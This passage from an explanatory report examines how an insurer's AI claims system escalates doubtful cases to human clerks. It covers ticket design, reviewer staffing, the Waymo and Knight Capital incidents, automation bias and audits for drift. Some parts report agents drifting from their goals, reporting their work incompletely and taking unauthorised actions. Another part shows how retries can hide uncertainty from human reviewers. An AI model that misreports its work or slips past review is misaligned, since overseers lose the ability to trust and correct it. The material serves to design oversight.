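5. The clerk records a decision and a reason. The system carries out the decision without scoring the claim again, resumes the work that depended on it, and stores the answer as a labelled case. If the clerk suspects a faulty rule, a copy goes to the manager who can suspend it.

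The deadline and the hold depend on how much harm a delay could do. Fifteen minutes is strict for the folded bill, since the policyholder has already been treated. For the hospital that calls at three in the morning, the insurer might allow five minutes and define the hold as a limited payment guarantee.

Authority is easy to overlook because a person can be competent and reachable without it. Australia's home-care assessors are not allowed to override the algorithm, so they would fail the second step however good their judgement was.

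### What the ticket must hold

A clerk who opens a ticket should be able to start work without reconstructing the case. She needs to know what stopped the system, what it has done, what it has not checked, what she has to decide, and what has to happen before the system can continue.

| Part of the ticket | The folded bill | The clinic's refused login |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | A fold hides the line that names the treatment | The clinic's records system rejects the insurer's login |
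| Work done | Found the policy and settled two readable bills | Tried the login twice, then stopped |
| Not verified | The treatment | The treatment, and why the login failed |
| Decision needed | Did the clinic give physiotherapy or a massage? | Should the insurer renew access or ask the clinic by telephone? |
| Work can resume when | The clinic confirms the treatment or a clear photograph arrives | A login succeeds or the clinic sends the record |

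Agents tend to be weakest at describing the work already done, which they reported incompletely in more than a third of the ImpasseBench tickets. If the ticket didn't mention that the system had settled two of the bills, a clerk might pay them again.

The ticket for the folded bill leaves out the system's decision to refuse and its score of 0.62. The insurer should log both but show them to the clerk only after she has answered, so they don't influence her.

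Tickets blocked by the same problem belong together. If 40 claims a day need records from the clinic that rejects the login, the insurer needs one person to restore access, rather than 40 clerks calling the clinic separately.

### Whether naming a person matters

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after ignoring 97 warnings. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

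Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock markets, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg. The function used to stop sending orders when a customer's purchase was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the function. When the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders for purchases it had already completed. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

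Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened. The emails referred to the order router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses.

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, so a single recipient might have ignored them just as the group did. Knight would have needed both to mark the emails as urgent and to give someone the job of answering them.

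Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the screen didn't show the account's limit, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a person with clear authority to disconnect the router could have saved a lot of money even after the opening.

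Better evidence about naming comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Darley and Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim fell silent, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. But the students faced a sudden emergency among strangers, while claims clerks have a job to do and a manager who can count what they leave undone.

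ImpasseBench, HiL-Bench and ImpossibleBench did not compare a named person with a shared queue, because each gave the agent at most one place to send a request. The case for naming someone in AI escalations therefore rests on indirect evidence. The insurer could compare the two itself by assigning a duty lead to half of its shifts and measuring how long claims wait before a clerk accepts them.

### What European law requires

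The EU's AI Act makes parts of this procedure compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it, detect and deal with anomalies, and intervene or stop it. Article 14 also calls for them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to be able to disregard or reverse that output.

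Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This closely matches the insurer's second step. But neither article sets a time limit for answering or requires a deputy, so an organisation could appoint a competent overseer and still leave a claimant waiting for weeks.

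These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety law covers, as The National Law Review reported that month.

The insurer may fall outside them even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but does not mention settling claims. It does include systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so a European version of Michigan's fraud software would probably need a competent overseer with the authority to reverse its findings.

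### Proposals for a common protocol

Several people have tried to standardise the exchange between an agent and the person it asks. Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) puts a separate program in charge of the agent. When a case needs a person, this program freezes it and contacts the people on a list in order until it reaches someone. The agent can't opt out, much as the insurer's model can't remove a claim from the queue.

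| | HEM | CHAP | CHEQ, as Sato describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an escalation | The controlling program or the agent | The agent, or a rule that requires review | The agent |
| What happens while it waits | No action may change the case | Depends on the rules of the workspace, and a quick question can have a default | No rule |
| What the person can answer | Approve, approve with conditions, redirect, end or postpone | Approve, reject, edit or pass on | Confirm or refuse |
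| Status in 2026 | One person's draft, which expires on 10 December | A company's draft, version 0.2 | Draft |

HEM can also reveal confident errors. If a fixed rule triggers an escalation and the agent has reported no uncertainty, the controlling program records the discrepancy for review. At the insurer, this would happen whenever a payment exceeded the system's authority and the score was 0.99. A clerk's decision on the same claim would show whether the agent was wrong, which the discrepancy alone doesn't.

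The freeze could be too broad for the insurer. If all of a policyholder's bills belonged to one case, HEM would hold the readable ones along with the folded one. To avoid this, the insurer would have to treat each bill as a separate case.

CHAP describes in more detail what happens between people. It distinguishes an agent that declines to decide from one that has crashed or run out of time, because only the first case leaves a question for a person to answer. It also records a shift change as a formal handover of the task, so that an open claim doesn't depend on a note in a chat. When a person edits an agent's draft, the log stores the exact changes and the reason.

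Neither proposal is an accepted standard. HEM is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, and its contents are still changing. The introduction has five types of human decision, while the table of contents lists six. HEM also doesn't specify how a request reaches the person, so an insurer that adopted it would still have to arrange the alerts. CHAP comes from Brightbeam AI, which has published two working versions of the software. Both versions pass the same tests, but those tests check whether programs exchange messages correctly, not whether a clerk answers.

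### How many reviewers 150 claims need

A rota of competent people still fails if too few of them are on duty. Suppose the insurer's 150 doubtful claims arrive at random over an eight-hour day and take six minutes each on average, though the times vary widely. That is 15 hours of work, and two reviewers have 16 hours between them, which looks like enough.

But the average claim would wait about 44 minutes before a reviewer opened it. For two reviewers who share a queue, the average wait is

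s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the day that the reviewers are busy. Here ρ is 15/16, or 0.94, and the formula gives 6 × 0.879 / 0.121, or 43.5 minutes. The wait is long because reviewers can't store up idle time. A quiet half-hour in the morning is lost, while a busy half-hour leaves a queue that takes most of the day to clear.

| Claims a day | Reviewers | Time busy | Average wait | Claims waiting over 15 minutes |
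|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 94% | 44 minutes | 66% |
| 150 | 3 | 63% | 2 minutes | 2% |
| 300 | 3 | 100% | Grows all day | Grows all day |
| 300 | 4 | 94% | 21 minutes | 46% |
| 300 | 5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 2% |

These long-run averages are in working time and apply when unfinished claims carry over to the next morning. If the queue starts the day empty, the early claims wait less.

A third reviewer cuts the average wait to about two minutes. If each reviewer costs 500 euros a day, three cost 1,500 euros, which is the 10 euros per claim that the insurer has assumed. Two would cost 6.67 euros per claim. The third reviewer saves about 100 hours of waiting a day across all claims, at a cost of roughly 5 euros per hour. That is a good price when a policyholder is waiting for treatment but a poor one when she only wants to be reimbursed by Friday.

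If escalations double to 300 claims a day, three reviewers can handle 240 and end the day about 60 behind. After a five-day week, 300 claims would be waiting, more than a full day's work for all three. The insurer needs to notice the change on the first day, and the duty lead is the obvious person to do it.

The deadline has to match the staffing. With three reviewers, only three or four claims a day would miss the 15-minute deadline, so alerts to the duty lead would be rare enough to deserve attention. With two, about 100 would miss it, and the duty lead would soon learn to ignore the alerts, as Knight's staff had learned to ignore their emails.

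Naming a clerk too early can also lengthen the wait. If the system assigned every claim to a particular clerk on arrival, a claim could sit behind a difficult case while another clerk had nothing to do. With three clerks, the average wait would rise from 2 minutes to 10, and with two, from 44 minutes to 90. The insurer's clerks therefore take claims from a common queue, and the duty lead answers for any that nobody has taken.

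### The evening Waymo's requests piled up

The staffing figures assume that claims arrive independently. But on 20 December 2025, a single substation fire in San Francisco led to thousands of requests. The fire cut power to traffic lights across nearly a third of the city, where Waymo was running driverless taxis.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. As the number grew, requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars stood still while they waited.

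A Waymo product director told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early in the power cut, but that the checks began to overload the system as the evening went on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo's own data, which recorded nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. At the same hearing, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

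The queue also blocked people trying to report the problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes an emergency dispatcher who waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, the head of the city's emergency department said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars also slowed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. A company can prevent this by reserving staff for urgent calls, even if they sit idle most days.

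Waymo had earlier told California's regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure".

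Stopping is a safe hold for a car only in the right place. Unlike a claim on hold, which blocks nobody, a taxi stopped at a junction blocks everyone behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the company handles each car as a separate case. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park, which is much closer to a safe hold.

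Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now adjusting them to the fleet's current size. Its main remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts, so that they would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of questions the cars ask without adding staff. The change is sound if the new information makes the cars more accurate, but risky if it only makes them more willing to act. Waymo's account includes no accuracy figures for the cars or the remote staff, so outsiders can't tell which it is.

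The insurer could face a smaller version of the same evening. Suppose a chain of clinics changes the layout of its bills overnight, and 120 extra claims reach the queue within an hour. Three reviewers can together handle 30 claims an hour and already receive almost 19, so clearing the extra claims would take them nearly 11 hours. But all 120 raise the same question of where the new layout shows the treatment. If the system grouped them into one ticket, the duty lead could answer it in a few minutes and return the claims to the system with the answer attached.

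### When the person gives the wrong answer

In another Waymo case, the escalation worked and the person answered quickly, but the answer was wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, though nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident.

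The NTSB has not yet determined why it happened, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the wording of the question may have made a mistake easier. The worker had to judge two things at once, because a "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A ticket could have a separate question for each.

The question also treated both answers alike, although a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait unnecessarily. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a stopped bus.

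The insurer can calculate when a second review is worth paying for. Suppose the first reviewer is wrong on 5% of claims and the second catches four in five of those mistakes. The second review then prevents a mistake on 4% of claims. If it costs 10 euros, it is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than 250 euros. For the folded bill, one clerk is enough. For a payment of 20,000 euros, the second review saves about 800 euros on average.

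American regulators began looking at how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025, and in December the company recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported in November that the US road safety agency was investigating whether that recall had worked. A software update can change when a car asks a worker for help, but it won't correct the worker's wrong answers.

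Reviewers who see the system's answer first make a different kind of mistake, which is to follow that answer when it is wrong. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but still fell from 82% to about 45%. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is the reason to hide the insurer's 0.62 refusal until the clerk has made up her own mind.

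Automation bias is especially costly for escalated claims because the system is wrong on so many of them. A clerk who approved whatever the system proposed would be right on only 60% of the doubtful claims, and the insurer would pay 10 euros per claim for a review that corrected nothing. If she instead examined some claims properly, getting 95% of those right, and approved the rest by routine, the review would be worth its price only if she approved no more than about 71% by routine.

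Too many requests encourage that habit. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well timed and justified an agent's requests for permission were. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.15 on programming tasks. A person who receives such requests all day has good reason to expect that the next one won't matter either.

The insurer can measure how often clerks approve decisions out of habit by mixing a few settled claims into the queue, each with a wrong decision attached. If it adds five a day and clerks approve three of them, it has a problem that response times would not reveal. The clerks should know about the tests, and a program must stop the test claims before they are paid.

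Help can do harm even when the helper means well and has the right information. Wu and colleagues gave five language models 397 tasks, including customer service, programming and research, and compared agents working alone with agents that could consult a person. Consulting a person raised the share of tasks solved by 8.4 percentage points on average. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't improve, apparently because it couldn't use the help it received.

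They then tested GPT-4.1 with a person who volunteered relevant information at a fixed moment instead of waiting for a question.

| Tasks | Solved alone | Person answers when asked | Person also volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

With the extra help, the agent solved 27 tasks it had failed when the person only answered questions, but it failed 13 it had solved without that help. On research tasks, the gains and losses were nearly equal, at eight and seven. Wu and colleagues examined the new failures and found that the person had spoken too early or had added redundant or distracting information. This gives the insurer a reason to let a clerk answer the question on the ticket without also telling the agent how to do the rest of its job.

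An AI system needs a separate way to ask for permission. On 35 tasks in which some actions required human approval, agents avoided unauthorised actions 51% of the time when they could only ask questions, 54% when they could only receive comments on their work, and 100% when the person could approve or block the action itself. A clerk who tells the insurer's agent that the treatment was physiotherapy has not authorised a payment, and the system should ask for that authorisation separately if the sum exceeds its limit.

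Another language model played the person in all of these tests, and the agents date from 2024 and 2025. A simulated person never gets tired, takes breaks or approves a request just to be rid of it. But when Wu and colleagues varied how the simulated person behaved, the share of programming tasks the agents solved changed by as much as 22 percentage points. In customer service, which is closer to a claims desk, the difference was less than seven points.

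### Who gets the blame

A named person is easy to scapegoat. If a clerk approves a forged bill, the record includes her name and the time of her decision, but it may not include the manager who set the threshold, the engineer who worded the question or the director who decided that two reviewers were enough. The operator in the Tempe crash was also formally responsible for the car, though it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

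The objection is a good one when the named person can't do the job. It is much weaker if the insurer checks that the person has the time, information and authority to answer, because those checks also show who failed to provide whatever is missing. With two reviewers, two-thirds of the claims would miss the 15-minute deadline even if neither reviewer took a break, and whoever decided on the staffing is responsible for that.

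The insurer can protect its clerks by logging, with each decision, what the ticket showed, how many claims were waiting and how long the clerk had. The log should also list the threshold, the wording of the ticket and the size of the shift, with the name of the manager who approved each. A clerk must also be free to say that she can't decide a claim and pass it to the duty lead. If she has to answer but may not admit doubt, she is in a worse position than the system, which can escalate when it is unsure.

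The insurer should hold the clerk accountable for looking at the claim and answering honestly, but it shouldn't punish her just because her answer was wrong. At the assumed 95% accuracy, even a conscientious team makes seven or eight mistakes a day on 150 claims. If clerks expect punishment for each one, they may refuse anything doubtful, or approve whatever the system suggests so that they can blame the system.

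Investigations can make the same distinction. The SEC mentioned the technician who missed Knight's eighth server, but it charged the company, which had no written procedure for a colleague to check his work. But Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argued that engineers should not treat the SEC's order as a post-mortem, because a post-mortem must explain how the event happened. A list of the controls a firm lacked doesn't explain why its staff thought they were doing the right thing when they removed the good software from seven servers.

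None of this will stop an employer who is determined to blame someone. But an anonymous queue wouldn't protect the clerk either, because the log would still record who clicked "approve".

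## How unattended systems drift, and how to catch it

The insurer can also use the log that protects a clerk from unfair blame to detect drift. The signs to look for depend on whether the claims have changed, the system has learned from its own incorrect outputs, or an agent has strayed from its task.

### When the world changes

A model trained on last year's claims may do worse on this year's. The effect is hard to predict: in Lee's supply-chain study, the pandemic severely reduced model performance on some tasks and hardly changed it on others.

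Hospitals have the same problem. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* lists changes in patients, medical practice and administration as causes of deterioration, and predicts that some models will become obsolete. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a way to measure the effect. The researchers trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on earlier years at two hospitals, with about 190,000 and 181,000 cases, and tested them on more recent years. They tracked how well the models ranked patients, how well calibrated they were, and how often each would have alerted staff. The insurer can track the same things, counting escalations instead of alerts.

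Both studies followed models that nobody corrected, so they can show whether the models got worse, but not whether sending doubtful cases to people would have prevented it.

An agent can also fall behind when the software around it changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks such as scheduling an event, after the agent had done a similar task on an earlier version of the software. Agents that relied on this out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time. After their first entry, they read back what the software had stored in only 30% of runs. When the researchers gave them a hand-written record of the earlier task that included this check, the agents repeated the check in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. The study compared kinds of experience, and no person corrected the agents. It suggests that the insurer's agents should reread each entry they make in a clinic's system,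 because a success message doesn't prove that the entry is right.

### When unreviewed answers become the standard

If the insurer retrains its system on past claims, each unreviewed decision can become a training example for the next version. Staff decide 150 of the 1,000 claims a day, so 15% of the training examples come from human decisions. If retries cut escalations to 51 a day, that share falls to about 5%, and the wrong decisions that the retries let through are treated as correct answers in training.

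He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme version of this loop. They trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained its successor on the same X-rays with the first model's reports, and repeated this over four generations. False reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the end, nearly all the reports were copies of one another. The paper contradicts itself on some other results, such as whether the models reported collapsed lungs more or less often, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

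He and colleagues did not test whether human correction would stop the decline. Two doctors edited 100 discharge summaries from a similar experiment and had to rewrite almost 88% of the text from the last two generations, but their corrections did not go back into training. The closest the researchers came was mixing real reports into the training data. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 211.5 on real clinical text when the training data were all artificial and 8.2 when a quarter were real. Adding more artificial data made the results worse. Real systems rarely train only on their own output, so they would probably deteriorate more slowly.

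The loop doesn't always cause a decline. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model labelled its own training data for progressively larger problems, and no person corrected the labels. On one task, when the model produced labels directly, their accuracy fell from 87.1% to 54.9%, partly because the problems got harder. When it instead built labels from the answers to smaller problems and filtered them automatically, more than 96% were right in every round.

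An agent that keeps a memory of past cases can reuse its mistakes even without retraining. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that stored everything with agents that stored only checked results. One agent answered 2,392 questions about health records, looking up four similar past cases each time. The others planned routes for a car and identified attacks on a network.

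| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that another model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. This is the most direct comparison of runs with and without human checking, but the human was simulated. Xiong and colleagues simulated the checker by comparing every result with the known answer, so it never made a mistake. The insurer's clerks do make mistakes, and they can't check every case. The simulated checker also only kept wrong results out of the memory, whereas a clerk who rings the clinic can add the right one. The results support checking answers before an agent reuses them, but they don't show how well escalating 15% of cases would work.

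Deleting an agent's mistaken rule may not stop the mistake from coming back. Suppose the insurer's agent writes itself a rule that a certain clinic offers only physiotherapy, and uses it to settle 40 claims. If a clerk notices the error and deletes the rule, the 40 claims are still on file, and the agent may infer the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested agents over ten rounds of memory updates, with no person correcting the memories, and found links between old and new lessons that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Their remedy is to keep the records of past runs, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. This had the highest average success in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, though some of the leads were small.

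*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) used people to identify wrong lessons in an agent's memory. When the researchers removed such a lesson, the error it described recurred in 30% of runs instead of 50%, and task success rose from 40% to 55%. With only 60 runs per condition, the gain in success could be partly chance. The remaining 30% suggests that the model was prone to the error even without the lesson.

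### When an agent leaves its task

In the share-trading tests by Arike and colleagues, the wording of the instructions greatly affected how much the agents drifted. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with newer models, and all of them kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model continue a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had bought for the old goal.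 An AI agent that processes insurance claims might likewise handle new claims correctly but leave a weaker model's earlier mistakes uncorrected. Neither set of experiments included a person who corrected the agents.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep a long task going. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models run a vending machine by ordering stock and managing money. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a Vending-Bench run lasted about 2,000 messages, and its successor simulates a full year and adds dishonest or hostile suppliers. These tests measure how well an agent works alone, so they can't show which failures a human manager would have prevented.

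The clearest measurements of accumulating errors come from document editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields. Each edit was paired with a second that should undo it, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. After each pair, a program scored how closely the content matched the original. Every edit began in a new session, so a mistake could affect later edits only through the document itself.

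| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Severe failures, defined as drops of at least ten points in one pair of edits, caused about 80% of the total loss, while many other pairs did almost no damage. A person who inspected one edit at random could therefore easily miss the damage in a badly damaged document. Comparing the latest version with the original would be more reliable, so the insurer should keep the original of every file that an agent edits.

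Laban and colleagues did not test having a person correct the document. If someone had restored it after every two edits, GPT-5.4 would presumably have scored about 94% each time instead of falling to 71.5%. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python programs almost without loss, and larger documents degraded more. Scores improved quickly between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so the newest models may do considerably better than those tested.

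Checking each step against a rule can miss gradual change. In a simulation, *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) built slow drift into an agent's behaviour and had a program check every action against fixed rules. The program found no violation in 3,000 steps, although the paper's own measure of deviation kept growing. A detector that kept updating its baseline included some of the drift in it and became less sensitive. The insurer should therefore compare its figures both with last month's and with those from a fixed month in which staff audited the system.

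A check at the end can catch what step-by-step rules miss, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that by then the agent may have wasted a lot of work. One audit partway through can help. In *AgentGUI* (2026), an agent had to produce 15 files from a simulated patient chart, and if any were missing, a second model, rather than a person, audited its work. Average completion rose after the agent responded to the audit, for models of every size, over 50 runs each. However, the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, and the paper reports no comparison with agents that got the same extra time but no comments.

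*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found no tested general theory of how they deteriorate. Some studies report gradual decline and others sudden collapse. The insurer can't look up a safe length for an unattended run, so it has to measure its own.

### What the log must record

The table shows what the log would record for the folded bill if a clerk decided it, and what it would record if the system retried until it was confident.

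| Entry in the log | A clerk decides | A retry decides |
|---|---|---|
| First answer and score | Refuse, 0.62 | Refuse, 0.62 |
| Attempts, with every answer and score | 1 | 2, the second "pay" at 0.93 |
| Model that answered, with its version | Main model | Main model |
| Fallback used, and why | None | None |
| Person who decided | The clerk's name | Nobody |
| Times of ticket, acknowledgement and decision | 10:02, 10:09, 10:31 | No ticket, decision at 10:02 |
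| Final decision | Pay | Pay |

The final decision is the same in both columns. The first score is the most important entry because nothing later can change it. The model version can explain a sudden change in scores after a supplier's update. The times show how long claims wait, and whether a clerk who takes eight seconds per claim could be reading the bills.

The log should also record the source of each final decision, so that the insurer can keep unreviewed decisions out of its training data or give them less weight.

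### Why fewer escalations may be bad news

Suppose escalations at the insurer fall from 150 a day to 51 because an engineer has switched on three retries. The log still records 150 claims a day scoring below 0.90 on the first attempt, but 99 of them now pass on a retry and never reach the clerk. A manager who sees only the number of escalations might think the system has improved. At worst, the retries raise the error rate among accepted cases from 3% to 6.8%.

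The same fall in escalations can have other causes.

| Cause | First scores below 0.90 | Escalations | Errors among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has improved | Fewer | Fewer | No higher |
| More of the claims are simple | Fewer | Fewer | Probably lower |
| Retries or fallbacks replace review | Unchanged | Fewer | Higher |
| The system has become overconfident | Fewer | Fewer | Higher |

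Comparing the number of cases the system is unsure about at first with the number it escalates reveals the retries on the first day. The comparison can't distinguish a better system from an overconfident one, because both numbers fall in either case. To tell the two apart, the insurer has to know how many accepted cases are wrong.

### The weekly audit

Every week, the insurer picks 250 accepted claims at random, about 6% of the 4,250 that the system decides in five working days. A clerk decides each one again without seeing the system's answer. If a share p of the accepted claims was decided wrongly, a sample of n claims contains np errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). In a sample of 250, the normal error rate of 3% gives an average of 7.5 errors with a standard deviation of 2.7, and a rate of 6.8% gives an average of 17 with a standard deviation of 4.

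The insurer sets its alarm at 16 errors. The table gives the chance that the alarm goes off, assuming the clerk makes no mistakes.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 250 claims | Alarm in the first week | Alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.5 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 4% | 10 | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 6.8% | 17 | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 25 | 98% | Almost certain |

The audit has about a two-in-three chance of catching the rise to 6.8% in the first week, and it raises a false alarm about once every five years. If the insurer lowered the alarm threshold to 13 errors, the audit would catch the rise 87% of the time but raise about two false alarms a year. The extra false alarms may be worth it if investigating each one takes only an afternoon.

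Small changes take longer to find. To catch a rise in the error rate from 3% to 4%, the insurer can combine 13 weeks of audits, which cover 3,250 claims. At 3%, those claims would contain about 98 errors. An alarm set at 123 errors would catch the rise about three times in four, with a false-alarm rate close to that of the weekly test.

The audit costs 2,500 euros a week. The retries cost the insurer almost 15,000 euros a week more than reviewing the doubtful claims did, so finding the problem one week sooner pays for nearly six weeks of audits. The audit takes five hours a day, which fits into the idle time of three reviewers if they always handle escalated claims first.

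An audit can also find an error present from the start, because it compares decisions with the right answers rather than with last month's figures. A random check of Michigan's fraud findings would have revealed their error rate even if there had been no sign of drift.

However, the clerk's own mistakes can invalidate the calculation. If she is right 95% of the time, she finds about seven of the 7.5 real errors but also disagrees with about 12 correct decisions. Those 19 disagreements would set off the alarm in a typical week with nothing wrong. A second reviewer should settle every disagreement before it counts, which removes most of the mistaken ones.

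The second reviewer should also see some claims on which the clerk and the system agree, because both may be wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use such expert-checked cases to correct the rest of an audit. In tests on partly artificial data, their method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using those cases alone. The method requires the insurer to know each claim's chance of being selected for expert review. The insurer can then check more of the foreign bills, where errors are common, and weight the results to get a fair average.

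Checking only the claims that look most doubtful can correct more errors per hour than a random audit, but the raw error count from such a sample is a poor guide to how often accepted claims are wrong overall. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods for choosing which automated labels a person should verify so that the final error rate stays near a target. On four labelling tasks, the error rate generally stayed near the target, though one method slightly exceeded it on photographs. The error guarantees don't depend on calibrated scores.

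Random audits are better at measuring errors than at removing them. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of all cases and training on the results lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most audits fell on cases the checker already handled well. They advise keeping a small, regular sample with known answers, because any figure that comes from the checker leaves out the errors it misses.

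### Why escalated cases alone mislead

The insurer still needs a separate audit, because the 750 labelled cases it gets each week from escalated claims can't be used to estimate the error rate of the accepted cases. The system escalated those claims because it was unsure of them, and it would have got 40% of them wrong, compared with 3% of the accepted cases.

Staff labels on escalated claims may not show a change. In the worst case for retries, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so 40% of the answers on the 51 claims that still reach staff are wrong, the same share as for the 150. The manager sees a steady 40% while the error rate among accepted cases more than doubles. A new type of forged bill that scores 0.97 is also missing from these labels, because nobody escalates it.

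Training only on escalated cases can also harm a model. Rajput and colleagues retrained small models only on corrected versions of answers that a checker had rejected. The models got worse whichever stronger model supplied the corrections, and after repeated rounds they could no longer produce usable answers. Larger models or better training methods may avoid this, but the training data would still lack the errors that the checker had accepted.

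Complaints don't supply all the missing labels, because they come mainly from people whose claims the system wrongly refused. Some labels also arrive late, for example when a clinic reports a mistaken payment after six months. The random audit supplies labels from the accepted cases within a week. The insurer should use some of these labels for training and keep the others only for testing.

### Drills

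An audit finds errors only after they occur, so the insurer can also run three drills that create the conditions for them. Each drill uses claims that a program stops before any money is paid.

Staff plant hard cases by submitting five bills with a fold through the treatment line, all of which should reach a clerk. If the system retries each bill three times, with a 30% chance of passing each time, the chance that all five reach a clerk is 0.343⁵, or about 0.5%. Five planted bills would almost certainly reveal the retries within a day. But this only tests for faults that somebody has thought of, so it can't replace the random audit.

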